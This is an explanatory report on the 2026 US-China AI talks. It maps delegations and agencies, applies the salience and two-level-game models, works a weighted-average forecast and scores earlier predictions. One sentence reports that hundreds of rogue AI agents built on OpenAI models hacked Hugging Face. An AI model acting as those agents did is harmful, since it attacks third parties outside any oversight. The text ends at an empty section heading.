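# Stakeholder mapping for US-China AI talks: who takes part and what each participant wants

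## What are the US-China AI talks, and who has taken part?

The US-China AI talks are a series of meetings on artificial intelligence between the governments of the United States and China. They began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed for two years and resumed in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject at three summits. Each government sends a small delegation of officials from particular agencies, each with its own task and superiors, though news reports tend to refer only to "the US" and "China". A diplomat and an export-control official can both speak for the United States and want different things from the same meeting. Anyone preparing for the talks or trying to predict them therefore needs to know who attended, who sent them and who could overrule them afterwards.

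A stakeholder is a person or body that can affect the outcome of the talks or be affected by it. A participant's position is what it demands, and its interest is the reason for the demand. In Geneva, for example, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, and their interest was probably access to the chips that Chinese companies need to train their models. A gatekeeper is a participant who must consent before a decision takes effect. The US Commerce Department is a gatekeeper on chips, because a promise to ease chip sales has little effect until the department changes its rules or grants the licences.

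Official talks (Track I) take place between governments, and unofficial talks (Track II) between experts who cannot commit their governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of meetings in Beijing in October 2025, where former officials, academics, think-tank experts and people from industry discussed semiconductors and other subjects. Despite its title, the agreement binds neither government. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs a similar dialogue with Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the purpose of that dialogue as testing ideas before governments have fully worked out their positions.

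Five official meetings up to early December 2026 dealt with AI in a way that both governments acknowledged.

| Date and place | Leads | Others present | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | US: Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council), Seth Center (State Department). China: Yang Tao (Foreign Ministry) | Officials from three American and six Chinese bodies | Separate statements, no joint text |
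| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia | Chinese announcement of an AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | Separate accounts |
| Late September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Huang again attended | White House fact sheet; both governments confirmed an incident channel |
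| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Bessent travelled with Trump | Chinese account of the meeting; American remarks to the press |

### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on the need for such a meeting at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists most fully who went to Geneva. Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce administers export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell certain technology abroad.

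The Chinese delegation drew on more bodies. Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led it. The ministry named him as co-chair in an account that Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, published in English. The delegation also included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. The Party holds final authority over China's government ministries, so an official from that office may have had more influence than its place at the end of the list suggests.

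American officials set low expectations for the talks. The day before, one told reporters that the two sides would discuss how each defines "risk" and "safety" and explain their domestic rules (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, South China Morning Post). The official did not expect a joint statement, and the two sides did not issue one.

Each government published its own account of the talks. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and affirmed the need for open lines of communication. In the Chinese version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese proposed the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and protested against American "restrictions and repression". The tone was otherwise cordial. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive",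 and the Chinese used nearly the same words.

### Why analysts call Geneva a mismatch

The common criticism of Geneva is that the two delegations were not counterparts, meaning officials or agencies with matching ranks or tasks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion turned to politics and trade as a result. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2026) gives much the same account and adds that the Chinese foreign-policy experts wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

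The two commentaries disagree about what the Americans came to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military applications of AI. Singer writes that the American side wanted a detailed conversation about AI's most extreme risks.

Documents from the time fit Singer's account better. In an earlier White House statement of the same title, dated 13 May 2024, the administration announced talks on "AI risk and safety" and linked them to the risks of advanced AI systems. The official who briefed reporters spoke of technical risks. Neither government mentioned military uses in the account it published afterwards. Officials may still have raised them privately, and "extreme risks" is Singer's wording rather than the administration's, but nothing on the public record shows that military AI was the main subject of the meeting.

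The contrast between technical Americans and political Chinese also needs qualifying. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and the White House named nobody else on its delegation, so outsiders cannot tell how many engineers either side sent. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, the agencies an American AI specialist would have wanted to meet. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, which is not mainly a technical subject.

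The two sides did differ in who led them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* pointed out that a regional department of the Foreign Ministry ran the Chinese side, with specialist agencies attending in support. The newsletter inferred that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with the United States, as it had seen earlier talks on climate. The American leads came from technology and national security offices and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk.

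A later meeting lends some support to the reading that the Chinese Foreign Ministry handled the Geneva talks as American affairs first and AI policy second. When Chinese and British officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, the director-general of the ministry's Department of Arms Control co-chaired it, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator all sent officials, as they had to Geneva, but the Geneva delegation had a different lead. This is thin evidence, since it rests on one comparison between meetings a year apart.

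### Beijing, May 2026

No second session followed Geneva. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement, because each government had its own reasons for the policy and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. Direct official talks on AI safety otherwise stopped for two years. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, aisafetychina calls this period a freeze.

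In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. Anthropic was therefore a stakeholder in the talks before any official had set a date for them.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing during Trump's visit of 13–15 May. China was the first to formally announce a result, on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published a list of outcomes two days earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but it had not formally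 announced an AI dialogue when Guo spoke, as Geopolitechs noted at the time.

The American version came from television interviews with Bessent and Trump, who differed in tone. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. He later ranked this among the three most important achievements of the visit. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor. China's Foreign Ministry spoke of promoting AI's development as well as governing it. Together, the three accounts made clear that officials would meet again, but not what they would discuss.

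It was also unclear who would go. According to rumours in the summer, a member of the Party's top leadership would head the Chinese side. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington, planned for 24 September. At the beginning of September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that the last official dialogue was still the one held in May 2024. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

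### New York, 20 September 2026

Officials returned to AI as part of trade talks. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation at an eighth round of economic consultations in New York. Bessent led the American delegation, which included Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end and names no other participants.

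The two governments described the AI part of the day differently. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry listed AI alongside tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement. Bessent spoke of a "very successful engagement" on trade and AI, but he also treated the day as preparation for a formal AI dialogue. He and Greer had discussed how to set one up, Mueller reported for Semafor in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026).

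Bessent also brought a US proposal to create a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

The Commerce Ministry's use of "first" is accurate only when read with the rest of its phrase, because the two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, led by the Foreign Ministry. The September talks used a new channel, which brought in new participants.

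At the 2024 talks in Geneva, a Chinese director-general met a White House senior director and an acting envoy. In New York, Vice-Premier He met Bessent, a member of the cabinet. He and Bessent were much closer counterparts in rank and task than the Geneva delegates, since both were in charge of economic relations with the other country. But they were also there to settle tariffs, and the published accounts don't mention either of the agencies that had led the American side in Geneva, or the Chinese science ministry or internet regulator. Specialists may well have accompanied them, but neither government said so.

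The choice of channel matters because officials who also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases can trade concessions on those issues for concessions on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against this in July. They wanted AI risk kept separate from bargaining over chips, and they wanted technical experts to join senior officials in the talks.

### The Washington summit and the SI Dialogue

Later the same week, Trump received Xi at the White House. On Friday 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", or SI Dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and according to the US, both leaders agreed to use it. *US and China agree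 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the wording and adds that the next exchange was due by November 2026.

The word "next" suggests that the White House already counted an earlier exchange, most likely the one in New York, as part of the dialogue. If so, the Chinese Commerce Ministry classified that conversation under trade, while the White House classified it under a separately named dialogue. This inference rests on one word, and neither government has explained how the two arrangements relate.

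The fact sheet also announced a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. Both governments publicly confirmed the channel on 26 September, along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An article by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026), but it is dated 25 September and predates the fact sheet by some hours. The article is still right in a narrower sense, because the fact sheet is an American document and not a text that both leaders signed.

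Berkowitz's Axios article, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), noted that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel. A finance ministry would hear about different incidents, and pass them to different people, than a military command or a cyber agency would.

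Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, moved quickly to limit the dialogue's scope, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). The Chinese delegation in Geneva had asked for nearly the opposite, with the United Nations at the centre.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026, and the dialogue since

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which co-organises the unofficial digital-economy talks, that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the SI Dialogue. In prepared remarks reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them.

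The presidents met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and for AI to remain always under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The article does not name the SI Dialogue. It uses "artificial intelligence" for what Xi said and "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump, so Xinhua had still not adopted the shared vocabulary announced in September.

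The American account was again oral. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That brief report also says the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but it does not attribute the phrase to either of them or explain what it covers. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The same report notes that on the Monday before the summit the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Chinese officials have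 protested against these controls since Geneva, and the department tightened them in the same week that the Treasury Secretary was helping to prepare a summit on cooperation.

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue has met separately. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentioned a separate session in these reports from Shenzhen or listed any members or attendees. The White House's November deadline has passed. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or the session may be late. So far, public accounts place only the two presidents and the officials in charge of trade and finance in official AI talks in 2026.

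Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. According to AsiaOne, the decisions they face there include the final tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

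## How do analysts work out who matters and what each wants?

Neither government has published a full list of participants in the 2026 talks, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. Two attempts appeared between the May summit in Beijing and the September talks in New York. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, mapped the Chinese side for American readers in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mapped both governments and sorted their agencies by function, such as testing models or authorising a deal.

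Together, the two works show most of a procedure that analysts use for many kinds of negotiation. The analyst lists possible stakeholders, infers what each one wants, rates how much power each has and how much it cares, identifies who can block a decision, and updates the map when people or rules change. Each step relies on different evidence, some of it much weaker than it looks.

### Listing the candidates

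Analysts usually start with past delegations. Sheehan listed the Chinese participants in the 2024 Geneva talks in the same order Beijing had. An attendance list shows which agencies a government was willing to send to meet the other side, but not who wrote their instructions.

The rank of a delegate can also mislead. China sent a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the 2025 summit in Paris. Sheehan suggests the change may reflect stronger Chinese engagement and the Paris meeting's different emphasis. He also gives a more ordinary reason: Chinese leaders believed their invitation to Britain had come at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at leader level. Asia Society, however, writes that a vice-minister of science represented China in Paris. Both accounts can be right, since delegations have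 many members, but an analyst who reads only one will list a different official depending on which it is.

Analysts can learn more about domestic policy work from the signatures on regulations. Several Chinese bodies often issue a regulation together, and the order of their names gives some idea of which one led. Sheehan noticed that from mid-2023 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, appeared as the second signatory on key AI regulations. This fitted what he had heard about China's leaders giving the commission an unannounced coordinating role. Signatures are less useful for identifying who approved the text beforehand. According to Sheehan, the bodies above the ministries matter a great deal for political direction and approval, but they rarely deal with regulatory detail and almost never issue regulations.

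Legal powers are the best evidence of who can stop something, because an agency that grants licences can also refuse them. But an agency may leave a power unused for years, or use it in a way that few people expected. Asia Society recounts that in June 2026 the US government used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5. An analyst who had listed the Commerce Department only as a regulator of chips would have missed its power over AI models.

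Sheehan drew two organisation charts for China, using dashed lines for relationships other than direct control. Some of these lines show control that exists only on paper, and others show real control that appears in no document. The planning commission has both kinds of tie. It is formally in the portfolio of Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, but He Lifeng used to run it and his protégé runs it now. Sheehan says he does not know how these ties combine in practice.

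None of these sources would lead an analyst to a private go-between. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report of 4 September, cites an anonymous source who said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. Analysts learn of such people from interviews and news reports, and usually have no second source to check those accounts against.

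### From positions to interests

To find the interest behind a participant's stated position, analysts look at where its money comes from and how it behaves.

A ministry's budget shows which tasks its leaders have to defend, though an agency can care a lot about a task that costs almost nothing, such as approving the wording of a diplomatic text. A company's revenue by country gives a rough measure of what it would lose if trade stopped, but leaves out the sales it hopes to make later, which may be the main reason it wants a rule changed. American law requires lobbyists to report their clients, their spending or income and the subjects they raised, but not which side they took. China has no comparable public register. Analysts therefore know more about what American companies want than about what Chinese companies want, and a map with few Chinese companies may only reflect that difference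 in disclosure.

A participant's actions are better evidence of what it wants than its words when those actions require it to give something up, but they still need interpreting. Around the beginning of September 2026, Chen reports, China signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement among G20 members that discourages AI-specific regulation. In roughly the same week, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". These acts would look contradictory if China were a single actor, but they may have come from agencies with different jobs, since it was the science minister, Yin Hejun, who was at the G20 event. Or Beijing may have signed to please Washington before a summit. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is right.

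Anonymous officials sometimes tell reporters what a government wants. Quartz (2026), summarising a Reuters report from July, wrote that China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. Chen's sources said that Chinese officials saw the talks as a major intended result of the September summit. Such statements can be well informed, but someone who wants a meeting has a reason to tell a reporter that the other side is keen.

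### Rating power and concern: the salience model

A long list of stakeholders is of little use until the analyst has ranked it. The best-known method comes from business research. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), Mitchell, Agle and Wood asked which stakeholders the managers of a company pay attention to, and answered with three attributes:

- **Power:** the stakeholder can get others to do what they would not otherwise have done, through force, material rewards or symbolic means such as prestige.
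- **Legitimacy:** others generally regard its claims or conduct as proper.
- **Urgency:** its claim cannot wait and matters a great deal to it.

"Salience" here means the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claim. It rises with how many of three attributes, power, legitimacy and urgency, they believe the stakeholder has. A stakeholder with only power is "dormant", one with only legitimacy is "discretionary", and one with only urgency is "demanding". A stakeholder with power and legitimacy is "dominant", one with power and urgency is "dangerous", and one with legitimacy and urgency is "dependent". A stakeholder with all three is "definitive", and managers tend to deal with it first.

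The labels fit some participants in the AI talks quite well. The terrorists and criminals whom Bessent wants to keep away from powerful models are dangerous stakeholders, because they helped to set the agenda even though nobody will invite them. The AI company Hugging Face is a dependent stakeholder. According to Chen, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked it in July 2026, so it has a legitimate and urgent complaint but needs a government to take it up. The US Commerce Department is dominant while officials discuss crisis communications and becomes definitive when they turn to chips. Mitchell, Agle and Wood stressed that stakeholders gain and lose attributes in this way, and that these attributes depend on other people's perceptions.

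That last point makes the model harder to apply to diplomacy. A company has one group of managers, but the talks have two governments, which may see the same stakeholder differently. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is one of the Chinese institutes skilled at evaluating models, but in 2025 the United States added it to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. Asia Society expects this to make the academy's participation awkward. A Chinese official could regard the academy as an obvious delegate while an American official could object to its presence, so an analyst needs to rate it once for each government.

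Analysts also judge each of the three attributes as either present or absent. This lets them tell a definitive stakeholder from a dormant one, but they cannot tell from it which of two definitive stakeholders will prevail or what kind of deal either would accept.

### What can win approval at home: the two-level game

Robert Putnam dealt with the second of those problems in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. At Level I, negotiators from two governments bargain over a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator seeks approval at home from the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support the agreement needs. Putnam called this approval "ratification", by which he meant any formal or informal decision needed to endorse or carry out a deal.

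Robert Putnam's central concept is the "win-set", all the deals that would win approval at home in a yes-or-no choice. Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country sells advanced chips and another wants to buy them, on a scale from 0 (no sales) to 100 (free trade). Institutions in the selling country would approve anything from 0 to 50, and institutions in the buying country anything from 30 to 100. The negotiators can then agree on any figure from 30 to 50. If legislators in the selling country refuse to go above 35, their negotiator can truthfully tell the buyer that nothing higher would pass, and any deal will fall between 30 and 35. If the legislators refuse to go above 25, no deal is possible. Putnam likewise concluded that a small win-set, the range of deals a country's institutions would approve, helps its negotiator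 bargain hard but also makes failure more likely.

He also separated two ways a government can break a deal. In voluntary defection, it abandons the deal because it expects to gain. In involuntary defection, its leaders meant to keep the deal but could not get it approved at home. According to Asia Society's account of the Chinese negotiators, the commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks but lack the authority to bring the military, security, industrial and planning systems into line. Those conditions favor involuntary defection. An American who treated every broken Chinese promise as bad faith would therefore sometimes be wrong, and so would a Chinese official who did the same with the US Treasury, which has little history of working on AI.

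Putnam's theory works best when negotiators bring home a text and someone votes on it. The AI talks have not yet produced a joint text, so analysts have to look for signs of approval in what agencies do after the talks, such as whether each government appoints staff to answer the incident channel announced in September.

An analyst can find the gatekeepers by asking, for each body on the list, whether a decision could take effect if that body refused. Most stakeholders can only delay a decision or make it more expensive.

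### Putting a number on the outcome: the weighted mean

Win-sets mark out the possible deals but do not show which of them is most likely. Some political scientists estimate that with a weighted average. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who has forecast political decisions for governments and companies, explains the method in *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009). He treats the average as a first estimate and then simulates the bargaining itself. The formula is:

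**forecast = sum(c·s·x) / sum(c·s)**

In this formula, *x* is the outcome a participant prefers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant's capability, *c*, is the most influence it could exert. Its salience, *s*, is how much it cares about this issue compared with its other business. This differs from Mitchell, Agle and Wood's use of "salience" for the attention a stakeholder receives. Multiplying *c* by *s* gives the participant's weight in the decision.

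The following example is invented, and its ministries do not represent real ones. A country must decide how freely its companies may sell AI chips to a rival, on a scale from 0 (no sales) to 100 (free sales).

| Participant | Preferred outcome (x) | Capability (c) | Salience (s) | Weight (c·s) | c·s·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 20 | 70 | 80 | 5,600 | 112,000 |
| Commerce ministry | 60 | 80 | 70 | 5,600 | 336,000 |
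| Foreign ministry | 10 | 70 | 60 | 4,200 | 42,000 |
| Chipmakers | 90 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 360,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **19,400** | **850,000** |

Dividing 850,000 by 19,400 gives a forecast of about 44. Without the chipmakers, the forecast is 490,000 divided by 15,400, or about 32. The chipmakers have the least capability of the four, but they raise the forecast by 12 points because they care most about the issue and their position is far from those of the foreign and finance ministries.

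The forecast depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the analyst rates the chipmakers' capability at 80 instead of 40, the forecast rises from 44 to about 52. The forecast also depends on how the country makes decisions. Using an average means assuming that everyone compromises. But the foreign and finance ministries together hold 9,800 of the 19,400 units of weight, slightly more than half, so if a weighted majority could decide, they could settle on 20 and ignore the others.

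Now suppose that existing policy stands at 50 and that the commerce ministry, which prefers 60, is a gatekeeper. If it dislikes too many sales as much as too few, it will accept only outcomes from 50 to 70, because anything else is further from 60 than existing policy is. It would therefore reject both the forecast of 44 and 32. The foreign and finance ministries want fewer sales than existing policy allows and the commerce ministry wants more, so policy will most likely stay at 50.

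The formula does not account for this because it gives the commerce ministry 29 per cent of the total weight, as though the ministry could only pull the average towards its own view. The other ministries could still reach 44 by offering it something it values on another subject (a form of issue linkage). An analyst who had calculated only the average would not know that such an offer was needed.

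Averages of this kind have predicted outcomes fairly well where researchers could test them properly. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König compared rival models on dozens of European legislative proposals, using positions and ratings collected from experts. Models based on bargaining and compromise, including a weighted average, generally predicted the outcomes better than models based on formal voting procedures. But those experts knew the participants well, and the laws that followed were public. No outsider can interview China's top leaders about how much they care about an incident channel, so for the US-China talks the formula is more useful for finding which guesses change the prediction than for the prediction itself.

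### Redrawing the map

A map of these talks goes out of date quickly. The Geneva channel and the State Department post whose holder co-led the American side both ended with the change of administration, Asia Society notes. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, the new head of the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, four days after he started. In June an executive order set up a voluntary, classified process for evaluating the cyber abilities of new models, which gave the security agencies a larger role in a subject the centre had largely handled. China's bureaucracy changes too, though less often in public. A 2023 reorganisation made the science ministry the office of a revived Party commission, and Sheehan describes the ministry's role as still unsettled.

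It helps to write down in advance what would change the map. Asia Society does this for Zeng Yi, a researcher who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. If he joined the Chinese team, Asia Society would see his presence as a sign of how Beijing meant to approach the dialogue. No published account of the New York or Shenzhen meetings mentions him, but those accounts name very few people, so it is not yet clear whether he has joined.

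### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

Officials, analysts and anonymous sources made several predictions about the talks before they began.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bessent, in May: meetings could begin within four to eight weeks (reported by Quartz) | The two governments held their first acknowledged AI talks after the summit on 20 September, about 18 weeks later |
| Sheehan: He Lifeng is the "most logical counterpart" for Bessent | He led the Chinese side in New York |
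| Sheehan: the planning commission would be a logical delegation lead; otherwise probably the Foreign Ministry's arms control department | Published accounts name neither as lead |
| Reuters' sources, in July: Bessent would lead AI talks in September, before Xi's visit (reported by Quartz) | He did, as part of trade talks |
| Chen's sources, on 4 September: talks devoted only to AI, in mid-September | Officials discussed AI and trade together on 20 September |
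| One of Chen's sources: He could lead, or possibly Ding Xuexiang; Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun could attend | He led; published accounts do not mention the other three |

Sheehan was right about He, but this was easy to predict, since anyone who expected the next meeting to look like the last would have named him. Chinese state media had already shown He and Bessent shaking hands in London in June 2025, before the first meeting of the trade consultation mechanism, and CGTN (2025) reported that September that He would travel to Spain for more talks with American officials. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that the two men also spoke by video before Xi's visit to Washington, with Greer on the call. Sheehan himself cited He's record as a "frequent Bessent counterpart" as one of his reasons, and he was advising Americans on whom to approach as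 much as predicting who would come.

His guess about the delegation was harder to make and has less support so far. He expected a specialist agency to lead a team drawn from several ministries, but the New York talks used the existing trade delegation. He could still be right if the SI Dialogue gets its own delegation.

Chen's sources were right about Bessent and close on the date, but they wrongly expected the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal with AI alone. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) describes a single meeting on both trade and AI, held at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Chen had not been able to find out where the talks would take place.

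The prediction about Kratsios and Yin is almost impossible to score because the source said only that they "could" attend, which would be true whether or not they came. The two do have a connection. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told reporters that he had a "great" meeting with Yin at the G20 event.

American officials predicted the talks less accurately than the anonymous sources did. In the version of Chen's report quoted earlier, a Treasury spokesperson said that the two sides "may meet in October", but in another version the spokesperson said that no meeting was planned. A White House official denied that any AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. Twelve days after Chen's report, Axios's *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that AI talks would take place that weekend. The denials may have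 been accurate at the time, since Chen's sources also warned that the plans could change. They may also have been accurate in a narrow sense, because a meeting only about AI never took place. Forecasters who want to score predictions need to define "AI talks" beforehand.

Predictions about the results were modest, and one proved largely accurate. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Chen that the results would probably be limited but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring AI incidents would be an important start. Three weeks later, the two governments announced an incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expected negotiators to try to define basic terms such as "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time. According to the White House, the two sides agreed on a new name for AI, but neither government has published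 a definition of a frontier model.

These forecasts are too few, and too many come from the same Reuters reporting, to show how accurate such methods are in general. They also concern the most visible part of the process. Sheehan warns that outsiders find it very hard to understand China's internal politics and its bureaucratic and personal "turf wars", and he calls parts of his own map "(informed) speculation". For example, he had heard that a vice-chair of the planning commission leads a working group on AI policy across the government, but he could not confirm it. Sheehan also says that he has never been a diplomat or arranged official talks, and that Washington cannot simply choose its counterparts because China also negotiates over who attends. The New York talks confirmed that He would sit opposite Bessent, but there is no public evidence from them on whether he could commit the internet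 regulator or the security services to an agreement.

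## Which American officials can shape or block a deal?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, but other officials control most of what he could offer China. The Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips and houses the government's main team for testing AI models. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote on which foreign companies to restrict. Congress writes the laws that these departments apply. President Donald Trump can overrule any department, and an agreement with China will make little progress if he opposes it.

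| Office | Holder (month of latest report, 2026) | Legal power | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Donald Trump | Authority over exports; last appeal on the Entity List | Any agreement |
| Treasury | Scott Bessent (November) | None over chip licences or AI models | The economic talks that now include AI |
| Commerce | Howard Lutnick (December) | Chip licences and export rules; chairs the Entity List committee; oversees the AI testing centre | Easier chip sales; exchanges on model testing |
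| State Department and National Security Council | Marco Rubio (November) | State's vote on the Entity List; a say in formal agreements | Removal of a Chinese company from the list; a formal text |
| Trade Representative | Jamieson Greer (September) | Tariffs and trade agreements | Tariff concessions |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios (September) | Advice to the president | Nothing by itself |
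| Congress | Both chambers | Laws and budgets; Senate consent to treaties | A treaty, or any promise that needs a new law |

### The president

The U.S. Code gives the president authority over export controls and requires coordination with the State, Treasury and Energy departments. The Commerce Department administers the controls day to day. Trump could therefore settle most disputes between departments by instructing his cabinet.

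His public remarks on limiting AI have been mixed. In May he told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails. On 24 September, the day he discussed AI with Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and contrasted it with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. The next day the White House announced the SI Dialogue.

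The remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump distinguishes between rules on who can obtain a powerful model and rules on what American companies may build. Keeping models away from terrorists and criminals, Bessent's stated aim for the talks, would burden American companies fairly little. A shared limit on training or releasing models would restrict them directly, and Trump argues that unfettered development preserves the American lead. This reading rests on a few short remarks, but if it is right, a joint limit on development would probably be the hardest kind of agreement to get him to approve.

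The president's views on chips have mostly reached the public through other officials. Bessent said on 13 November that the president had made it very clear that China should not receive Nvidia chips above the H100, a widely used AI chip, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026).

### What follows from Treasury's lead

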